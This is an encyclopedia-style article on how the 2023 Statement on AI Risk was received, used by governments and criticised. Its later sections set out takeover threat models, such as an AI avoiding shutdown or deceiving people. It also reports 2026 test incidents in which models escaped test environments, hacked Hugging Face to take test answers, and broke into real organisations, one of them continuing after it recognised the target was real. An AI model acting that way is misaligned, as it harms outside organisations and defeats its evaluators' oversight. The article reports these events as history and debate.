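# Reception and criticism of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 Statement on AI Risk

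## What the Statement said and what its signers meant by it

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence warning about artificial intelligence that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk* page gives the text: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Extinction risk here means the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, either because people misuse it or because AI systems escape human control.

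The Statement came out six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The New York Times journalist Kevin Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that people worried at the time that AI would spread propaganda and eliminate office jobs. CAIS asked readers to take a far larger danger seriously, and people who were building the technology signed the Statement. Critics soon objected that the danger was not real, that talk of it distracted from the harm AI was already doing, and that the companies had signed out of self-interest. How well each objection applies depends on what the signers had agreed to, and they differed about that.

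### One sentence instead of a letter

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of a single-sentence statement because more people could agree on it than on a longer letter. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that when he went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, he already feared that very capable systems could cause human extinction. He hoped the experts had good reasons not to be afraid, but found that almost nobody was thinking about the risk. For most of his years in the field, he said, the subject was taboo and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

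In the Statement's short preamble, CAIS wrote that experts, journalists and policymakers were discussing many urgent risks from AI, but that people could still find it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. CAIS intended the Statement to open up that discussion and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. A researcher who is privately worried but assumes that colleagues are not has a reason to keep quiet, and a public list of names removes that reason even if it changes nobody's opinion of AI.

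Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, described the Statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. For this purpose, the names mattered more than the wording, because many people, even inside the field, wrongly believed that there were only "a handful of doomers". CAIS first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it.

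### Who signed and who did not

CAIS listed Hinton and Bengio first, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came next. CAIS sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", with Hassabis and Amodei in the first group and Altman in the second.

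Many signatories worked outside AI, including the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the climate scientist Alan Robock, the former United Nations disarmament chief Angela Kane and the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid. Roose counted more than 350 names on the first day. A day later, TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) put the number above 370. The three researchers were Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A week after the Statement's release, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported signatories from more than two dozen countries, including Russia, India and Pakistan.

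The organisers checked signatures by email confirmation or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They did not publish the name of everyone who signed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz signed but found his name and others missing, according to his *AI #14* (2023). CAIS wanted every published signer to have a certain standing, believing this would give the list more authority. This suited a list meant to encourage hesitant people, but it also means the list doesn't show what share of AI researchers agreed.

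CAIS remarked in its press release that leaders from Meta had not signed. The most conspicuous absentee was Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. The Decoder's *Existential risk* connected Meta's absence with its open-source policy and its LLaMA models. It also noted that Gary Marcus was missing, although he had just testified to the US Senate in favour of more AI regulation. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had both called for a halt to AI training two months before, were also missing. The absence of a name is poor evidence of that person's opinion, since LeCun dismissed the danger while Musk had publicly asked for more than the Statement did.

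### The pause letter and the Statement

Musk and Wozniak had signed the pause letter of March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, organised the letter, which called for a six-month halt to the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as the Fortune journalist David Meyer (2023) recalled in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. Meyer observed that the 22-word Statement was hardly more nuanced, but that it dropped the call for a pause.

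The two texts had some signers in common. Bengio signed both, and so did Yi Zeng, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. People who wanted a halt could sign the Statement as the reason for one, while Altman, who favoured government licences for the makers of the largest models, could sign it and continue training such models.

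It is also easier to tell whether the pause letter worked than whether the Statement did. The pause letter visibly failed, since research continued and today's systems are far stronger than the original GPT-4, as the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records. The Statement made no demand that could be checked in this way. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute again made a demand that could visibly fail, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

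### What the words commit a signer to

The Statement ranks priorities but gives no probability, date, cause or policy. The economist Garett Jones, whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked the word "mitigating" because halving even a small risk counts as mitigating it. Jones also thought that mentioning both pandemics and nuclear war left a wide range of outcomes open. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that the word "extinction" specifies the outcome and leaves only its likelihood open.

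Even a low likelihood can justify the ranking. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies means an expected loss of eight million lives, not counting the generations that would never be born. People can therefore sign in good conscience whether they put the chance at a tenth of a percent or above half.

The phrase "global priority" is looser than it sounds. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the same day as the Statement, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that global priorities should be the most important and also the most urgent problems humanity faces. They doubted that extinction from AI was as pressing as a pandemic still under way or a nuclear threat that Russia's war in Ukraine had made imminent. Their test is stricter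 than the Statement's wording, which calls only for *a* priority, and governments have reason to prepare for pandemics even in years without one. Hendrycks made this point in the press release, noting that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19.

Lazar and colleagues also found the phrase "risk from AI" ambiguous. They thought it suggested an autonomous machine running amok and left out people who use AI recklessly or maliciously, though such people would be dangerous much sooner. The phrase is ambiguous, but CAIS had not meant to leave those people out. Shortly before the Statement, it had published a discussion of Bengio's views on how AI could threaten humanity, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarised. Bengio listed four routes, and the main one was a malevolent human who instructs an AI to do harm. The others were a badly specified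 goal, a harmful subgoal that the AI adopts while pursuing a harmless goal, and a kind of evolutionary pressure that favours selfish systems.

CAIS itself blurred the most important distinction, between how much attention the risk from AI deserves and how large that risk is. The signed sentence lists AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a risk that deserves the world's attention. The headline of CAIS's press release put the "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the dangers and was not in the text people signed. Further down the release, Hendrycks returned to comparing efforts, saying that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that "the same level of effort is needed" for future AI systems. The release also refers to "advanced, future AI systems", a limit that the signed sentence lacks.

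### How signers explained their signatures

At least one signatory supported the effort the Statement called for but disagreed about the size of the danger. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, was surprised when he saw the first headlines about extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a blog post of 1 June 2023, he wrote that he did not believe AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought it comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had taken the Statement to mean that. He had reasoned that the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which was "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

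Schneier's reading of the comparison was sound, and close to what Hendrycks said about effort. But the Statement presupposes that AI poses some risk of extinction, which Schneier denied. Hendrycks told the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

Krueger, who proposed the Statement, is at the other end. Henri Mattila reported in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. By January 2026 Krueger wanted stronger words than "a global priority", and he titled his argument *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026). Two months later, in *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), he regretted that the world had not listened in 2023 and called for a global shutdown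 of advanced AI development, which he said governments could bring about by controlling or eliminating the specialised chips it needs.

Other signers drew milder conclusions. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Hassabis invoked the precautionary principle, which calls for guarding against grave harm before its likelihood is established. He took it to mean building and deploying AI "with exceptional care". The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time. In *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), Yi Zeng called for research and extreme stress tests for every way AI might threaten human existence, and for a Global AI Safety Committee that included all countries. MIRI notes that Zeng also told the UN Security Council that the risk of extinction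 would be present in both the short and the long term.

Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. Because the company heads had not done so, they inferred that most signatories must think runaway AI is some way off and needs a scientific advance that nobody can yet foresee. Schneier endorsed this passage. It is a guess about the signatories in general, and it overlooks the possibility that they thought the danger neither immediate nor remote. Hinton seems to have held a view like this. CAIS reported in its newsletter that he had once expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did by the spring of 2023. The guess seems more plausible for the systems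 of 2023. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* still cited that year's International AI Safety Report for the view that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, though the article also mentions recent AI agents that acted autonomously and maliciously.

### The complaint that the sentence explains nothing

The Statement was read in such different ways that its vagueness was easy to criticize. Journalists at DW noted that it left out what the risks were, how severe the signers thought them, how to reduce them and who should do it, and that even the preamble was more than twice as long as the Statement. Roose made a related complaint about the wider debate, that researchers who predict society-wide disruption sometimes do not explain how it would happen. This is a serious omission for a claim as large as extinction, because without knowing the steps that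 are supposed to lead to it, readers cannot test the claim and governments cannot tell which step to block.

Hendrycks had left the detail out on purpose. He told Fortune that the core message can get lost in longer statements and that "people might object to small details". He told Roose that the Statement named no policies because CAIS had not wanted to dilute the message by pushing "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". He hoped that it would prompt others to think about policies that could reduce the risk. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the signatories kept to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail also suited the company heads because it did not limit their future options.

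The defence works for a text meant to show that many experts were worried. George McGowan, another commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, supposed that CAIS had chosen the strongest wording that all the important signatories would accept, so that the least worried of them set its strength. If so, each further detail would have lost signatories. A sentence on how AI might cause extinction might have put off those who feared terrorists with AI-designed weapons more than AI systems beyond human control, and a sentence on remedies would have revived the dispute over the pause. Because the Statement left out such details, the signatures don't show support for any particular account of the danger or estimate of its size. Schneier's signature is a bigger problem for the organisers, because even this minimal wording was stronger than what he believed.

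CAIS explained the danger elsewhere. Besides the discussion of Bengio's four routes, it released a long paper in June 2023, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. In CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #11*, the organisers wrote that it was worth asking why exactly AI is such a risk, and they offered the paper as a comprehensive answer. CAIS therefore did have an explanation, contrary to the charge that it had none, but the paper does not show what Hassabis, McKibben or Tribe had in mind, since it was not part of what they signed.

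## How the press and governments used the Statement

The first reports focused on the executives who signed the Statement. CAIS had put Hinton and Bengio at the top of its list, and DW followed that order in its article but ran it under a headline about "top AI executives". ABC introduced the signatories with Altman and Hassabis, and its reporter wrote that the world's biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) also named the two company heads before Hinton. Executives who warn against their own product make better news than professors, and their names probably brought the Statement more attention than the scientists' names would have. Their involvement also led people to ask what the companies had to gain.

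DW reported that CAIS had timed the Statement to coincide with a meeting in Sweden of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, where AI regulation was a likely topic. Altman had already threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's draft AI law and then partly withdrawn the threat. On the day of the Statement, EU officials said that their industry chief, Thierry Breton, would meet him in June to discuss how OpenAI would apply the law.

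Some supporters treated CAIS's selective list of signatories as proof of wide agreement. Connor Leahy, the head of the London AI company Conjecture, told ABC that the Statement showed it was "commonly accepted that the threats from AI are real".

Sceptical pieces appeared the same day, including the reply by Lazar and colleagues and a piece by Goudarzi, who asked why companies kept improving a technology they feared so much. Goudarzi quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from their own practices. The Atlantic published an article headed "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy" on 2 June, and Salon and MIT Technology Review had published critical articles by 12 June.

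### From a priority to a danger

The Statement on AI Risk says that the risk from AI deserves attention alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many readers instead saw the claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, an interpretation that CAIS's own press release had encouraged. The Washington Post, for example, ran the headline "AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say".

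On 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated the stronger claim, telling journalists that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023). He did not name the Statement but almost certainly meant it, since he was speaking two weeks after it came out and attributed the warning to the technology's own developers.

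The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, then changed the claim a second time. Guterres had reported what the experts thought and asked people to take it seriously, but the headline of Massoud (2023), *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'*, presented the comparison as Guterres's own warning. Massoud quoted the Statement but ended the quotation just before the words about pandemics and nuclear war, so readers could not see what the signers had compared.

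Guterres had called the briefing to discuss hatred and lies on digital platforms. Right after the warning about AI, he said that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing". He stated the experts' fear in its strongest form and made a version of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms.

A month later the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the threats of AI to international peace and security. According to UN News' *Guterres calls for AI 'that bridges divides', rather than pushing us apart* (2023), the United Kingdom convened the meeting as holder of the Council's rotating presidency. Yi Zeng, who had signed the Statement, spoke there about extinction, but his presence is not evidence that the Statement prompted the meeting.

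### The British government and the Bletchley summit

Britain is the best-documented case of a government using the Statement, but much of its AI policy came earlier. In March 2023 the government had published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators. On 24 May, six days before the Statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", so Sunak already knew before the Statement that the companies took extinction seriously. The company heads also agreed to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding and was to work on AI safety.

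STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* that Rishi Sunak shared the Statement on Twitter when it came out and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports that AI posed "an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars", and that he wanted them to be reassured. In the New Statesman, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, juxtaposed the prospect of everyone dying with the government's "pro-innovation" approach, which Hayward called "keenly light touch".

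On 7 June, eight days after the Statement, the UK government (2023) announced that it would host the first major global summit on AI safety. Its press release opened with the rapid advance of AI and the benefits it was already bringing, but journalists connected the summit with the Statement's comparison. The headline of City AM's *Sunak in DC*, for example, mentioned the creators' "nuclear war" risks. Eight days is a short time to conceive an international summit and agree to announce it, and Sunak had already raised AI with other leaders at the G7 meeting in Japan in May. The Statement may have made the announcement more urgent or easier to defend, but the order of events does not show that it gave Sunak the idea.

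Sunak was still cautious about the claim itself that month. When an interviewer at London Tech Week asked whether he believed there was an existential risk, he first talked about jobs and misuse. He then described a debate about risks that "some would call existential", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. Hassabis, who had signed the Statement and was advising the government on AI, spoke alongside him.

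Rishi Sunak made the clearest use of the Statement in a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak, 2023). He listed the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime, followed by what he called the most unlikely but extreme case, that humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then quoted the Statement in full. This tied extinction to loss of control, although the Statement also covers deaths from deliberate misuse.

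Sunak immediately added that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" this risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a duty to act because so many of the biggest AI developers were warning of the danger. His argument depended on who had signed the Statement, which was the effect CAIS had hoped for when it published the names. Short reports could easily leave out his reservations. Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) opened by attributing the Statement's claim to Sunak himself.

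In the speech, he said Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, so that companies no longer marked "their own homework". At Bletchley it would seek the first international statement on the nature of the risks and propose an expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of AI science. The government would also spend heavily on computing power and on using AI for the public good. He ruled out a rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Five months after the Statement, British law still fitted Hayward's description of a light touch, though the state had begun to examine the models itself.

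### Washington keeps to its line

The White House gave a much less substantial response. When reporters asked about the Statement, press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that to seize its opportunities "we must first mitigate its risks". She was repeating existing policy. Although the Statement begins with the word "Mitigating", the administration had already been using the term for weeks. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), held on 4 May, a senior official described an approach to "harness AI benefits and mitigate the risks".

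But her tone had changed since earlier that spring, when a reporter asked her about a warning over AI after the pause letter, and she and several others in the briefing room laughed. She said the White House had seen the letter and already had a "comprehensive blueprint in place", according to The Independent. The laughter may have been partly about the reporter, since she remarked on his delivery, but it still illustrates the embarrassment that CAIS wanted to remove.

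On 1 June, two days after the Statement, President Joe Biden said at the US Air Force Academy's graduation ceremony that some scientists were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". He attributed this to a meeting with eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office (Washington Examiner, 2023). Fox News noted that he had also met the heads of AI companies in early May and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". His June remarks continued those conversations and did not mention the Statement.

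Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, signed the Statement. His signature was a more definite endorsement than anything the White House offered, although he did not sign on behalf of the House of Representatives.

### The European Commission quotes it in full

On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave her yearly address to the European Parliament. The text of her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023) contains the whole Statement, which she attributed to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She cited it as a reason not to underestimate "the very real threats" of AI.

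Von der Leyen then asked the Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act quickly. The Statement did not prompt the law, since she had promised a legislative approach to AI before she took office. She also proposed an international body modelled on the IPCC, in which scientists, technology companies and independent experts would assess AI's risks and benefits. Sunak made a similar proposal six weeks later. Both leaders quoted the Statement before asking for an expert panel, which suits a text that warns of a danger without saying how large it is. But von der Leyen also used the warning to introduce a third proposal, opening Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups, which would help companies build more AI.

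Sunak and von der Leyen read the Statement aloud, which preserved its claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sunak, in his first remarks to broadcasters, and Guterres, in his briefing, paraphrased it as a claim about how large the danger is.

### The House of Lords objects

The most detailed official criticism came from the British House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence for its 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*. Members welcomed the government's efforts but said it had "recently pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". They called concerns about existential risk, which they defined as a global threat to human life, "exaggerated" and said they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

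The committee cited the Statement in a footnote to support its claim that people had compared the long-term impacts of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. It then gave estimates of two to five billion deaths from an uncontrolled nuclear exchange and more than seven billion from a biological extinction event. This is again a comparison of dangers, which the signed text does not make.

The committee was more cautious in the body of the report than in its summary. It thought it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within ten, but accepted that the chance was above zero. One witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that current models could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. The Statement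 gives no timeframe for the risk, so a signer could accept all of the committee's forecasts. The committee and the signers disagreed about whether a remote danger of this size should be a priority now.

The committee thought events that might kill more than 1,000 people in Britain were unlikely within three years, but did not rule them out. It called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models and thought it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms. Its call for mandatory tests was stricter than Sunak's policy, even though he had quoted the extinction warning and the committee thought it exaggerated.

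### What Americans thought of it

Three days after the Statement's release, the think tank Rethink Priorities began an online poll of Americans' views on it. Researchers Jamie Elsey and David Moss recruited 2,503 adults and analysed the answers of the 2,407 who consented and passed attention checks. They adjusted the results to match the US population by age, education, party and other traits. Respondents read the Statement, then said how strongly they agreed or disagreed with it and how strongly they supported or opposed it.

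| | In favour | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 59% | 12% | 26% |
| Support or oppose | 58% | 18% | 22% |

People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the Statement, but a majority of every age group supported it. Elsey and Moss warned that people who agreed with the Statement might not agree with specific policies to carry it out.

They also asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but a minority of very high answers pulled it up. The median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. The answers seem to depend heavily on the form of the question. In an April survey that offered verbal categories, an estimated 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, when people had to give a percentage, only about 13% would have answered zero.

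Agreement with the Statement did not mean that people were worried day to day. An estimated 68% of Americans worried about the effects of AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" at most. Worry had barely changed since April. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one chosen in April, where 50% would mean no difference. The first days of headlines had not visibly alarmed the public, though the June poll came too soon to measure any slower effect.

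The researchers then asked a new sample why people disagreed with the Statement. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, many respondents argued that other threats were more imminent, and 8.8% said that AI would remain under human control. According to Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them thought it might pose other risks. Part of the opposition was therefore to how the Statement ranked AI against other threats, without denying that AI was dangerous.

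*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people who want a civil-society movement for AI safety should not talk to the public directly about existential risk, and discusses the Statement as a much-publicised example of such talk. The poll gives this argument some support, since most respondents agreed with the Statement but few were worried enough to be likely campaigners. But CAIS wanted the Statement to make experts speak more freely, and it could do that without prompting mass protests.

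### Later campaigns and the warnings of 2026

The campaign group ControlAI took the message to legislators. The headline on its *Superintelligent AI* page reads "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The Statement also relied on experts and a comparison with nuclear war, but the headline follows the press's version of it in calling the dangers equal. ControlAI also asks for a prohibition on superintelligent AI, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The signers never endorsed such a prohibition as a group.

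More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers have backed the campaign, including Viscount Camrose, who answered the Lords committee's questions about catastrophic risk when he was AI minister. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024. These figures suggest that talk of extinction can persuade politicians even if it leaves most of the public calm, though being listed as a supporter on a website takes little commitment.

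Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, also endorsed ControlAI's campaign. Like the 2023 Statement, his institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025 is a short text with a list of prominent names. However, the institute had used open letters before CAIS did, and its demand for a prohibition builds on its earlier pause letter.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon drew more attention to the risk of extinction than most of these efforts did. He resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post passed 150 million views within days, Constantin reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). Coxon had spent about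 three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said he had left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares.

Other researchers supported the Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI developers were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop.

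None of these remarks uses the Statement's words, and they go well beyond it by giving probabilities and dates. But Coxon's main point, that the people who build AI fear it could kill everyone, was what CAIS had tried to make common knowledge in 2023 with the signatures of three company heads. It still startled many people three years later, which suggests that the Statement had reached officials and journalists more thoroughly than the general public.

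The company heads spoke up within days. Amodei said that the industry needed to slow down. He warned that without more time for safeguards, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months. Altman wrote that companies should coordinate on safety without waiting for legislation, and that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", though it need not stop. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported these calls alongside disclosures that summer by Anthropic and OpenAI that their models had hacked into other organisations during testing. Some observers noted that people had disabled some of the models' guardrails, but the signers in 2023 had no such hacking incidents to cite.

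On 23 September, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reported that Altman and Amodei were urging world leaders to work together on governing AI before it outpaced humanity's ability to control it. Both men had signed the Statement, so its signers were still central to the debate, even where its text no longer appeared. They still faced opposition within the industry. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasted Amodei with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said the idea that AI could wipe out humanity was nonsense.

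## The objections that the danger is unreal and distracts from present harms

Scientists had dismissed the danger long before Huang called it nonsense. Many critics of the Statement also argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. Either claim can be true without the other. Even if the danger is real, warnings about it could draw attention away from people whom a biased algorithm has refused a loan, and mistaken warnings might not cause any distraction.

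### Yann LeCun and the turbojet

In June 2023, LeCun told reporters whom Meta had invited to Paris that asking about AI safety was like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had invented yet. He said careful engineering later made the turbojet one of the most reliable machines in existence (Kahn, 2023, *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*). In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that engineers "haven't even begun to solve" the problem because they have no good design for a superintelligent system. On this view, there is nothing definite to make safe, because nobody can say which part might fail.

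LeCun expected machines to surpass human intelligence, though only after years or decades, according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He found it preposterous that developers might build such a machine by accident and lose control of it before they noticed. He argued that it would run in a data centre with an off switch. He also trusted people to test powerful systems thoroughly in sandboxes, isolated computing environments where software can't damage anything outside, before giving them any power.

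He thought people were worried because they pictured a stronger version of the large language models behind ChatGPT. He agreed that those models were unsafe, but predicted that developers would almost completely abandon them within a few years. Large language models are still central to the industry, so researchers who study the safety of their successors have far more evidence to work with than anyone had for the turbojet in 1930.

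TIME's editors pointed out another weakness of the comparison in a note: the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers. The main reason to prepare before the capability exists is that nobody could learn from an extinction as engineers learned from crashes. Krueger, who later proposed the Statement, had made the case for preparing early with Andrew Critch in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They wrote that experts disagreed about when machines would match human intelligence but mostly expected it this century, so it seemed prudent to start some research at once. They also argued that AI could threaten human existence without reaching human level, in which case research that waited for a design for superintelligence would start too late. Bengio replied that the systems of 2023 were nowhere near posing such a risk, but that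 nobody could say where AI would be a few years later.

LeCun's argument still implies a limit to early preparation, because nobody can write detailed safety specifications for an unknown machine. People can, however, learn to monitor and contain the machines they have.

### Whether there is a route to extinction

A week after the Statement, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in a letter headed *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* that he did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He thought AI was improving healthcare and education, and making cars safer and food cheaper. He also found some merit in the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's comparison of fear of AI to earlier panics over novels, lifts and cars.

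The benefits affect how much progress is worth giving up for safety, but they do not make extinction less likely. Past panics are a reason to distrust alarm in general. But Ng conceded that prominent scientists he respected, including Hinton and Bengio, shared this latest fear, and he promised to talk to people who might explain the danger to him.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered how AI might cause human extinction. One species usually drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI does none of these, they argued, because it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and a superintelligent system would have reason to keep them alive. That would change only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. Each step towards such an economy would be a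 "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene. Richards and colleagues accepted that extinction was possible but thought it extremely unlikely.

They also compared the case for making extinction a priority with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation justifies belief in God. If a loss is infinite, any probability above zero outweighs everything else. The comparison works against people who treat extinction as an infinite loss, but not against the simpler calculation that multiplies eight billion lives by a one-in-a-thousand chance. Both of those numbers are finite, and the dispute is over the probability.

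The mathematician Olle Häggström sets out the opposing case in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024). The case needs two premises, that people can build a machine far better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain power, and that such a machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare. The second premise rests partly on the idea that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very clever system could pursue almost anything. It also rests on the idea that many different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding being switched off and acquiring resources, because these help a system finish any task. Hinton made the argument briefly in September 2026, saying that an AI might derive subgoals "that cause it to want to get rid of people", as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

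Häggström also answers the point about dependence on human labour, arguing that a system without robots could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. Richards and colleagues had considered this and recommended training people to resist manipulation by today's AI. That is sensible, but it might not be enough against a much more skilful manipulator.

Neither side can calculate a probability from these arguments. The arguments do offer an answer to Ng's question, although each step in it is open to dispute. The optimistic case depends heavily on people noticing the checkpoints and acting on them. Schneier, who signed the Statement but doubted that AI would cause extinction, also expected any new security risks to be visible long before they arrived.

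### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 two companies disclosed that their models had hacked into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI (2026) had been measuring how well several models could attack computer systems, with the usual safeguards reduced. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in it and got online. They identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of the test answers, then broke into its servers and took the answers. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal.

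Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The oldest of the three models involved recognised that its target was real and carried on. Another noted that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest broke in, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Meta reported a similar case in August, according to ABC7.

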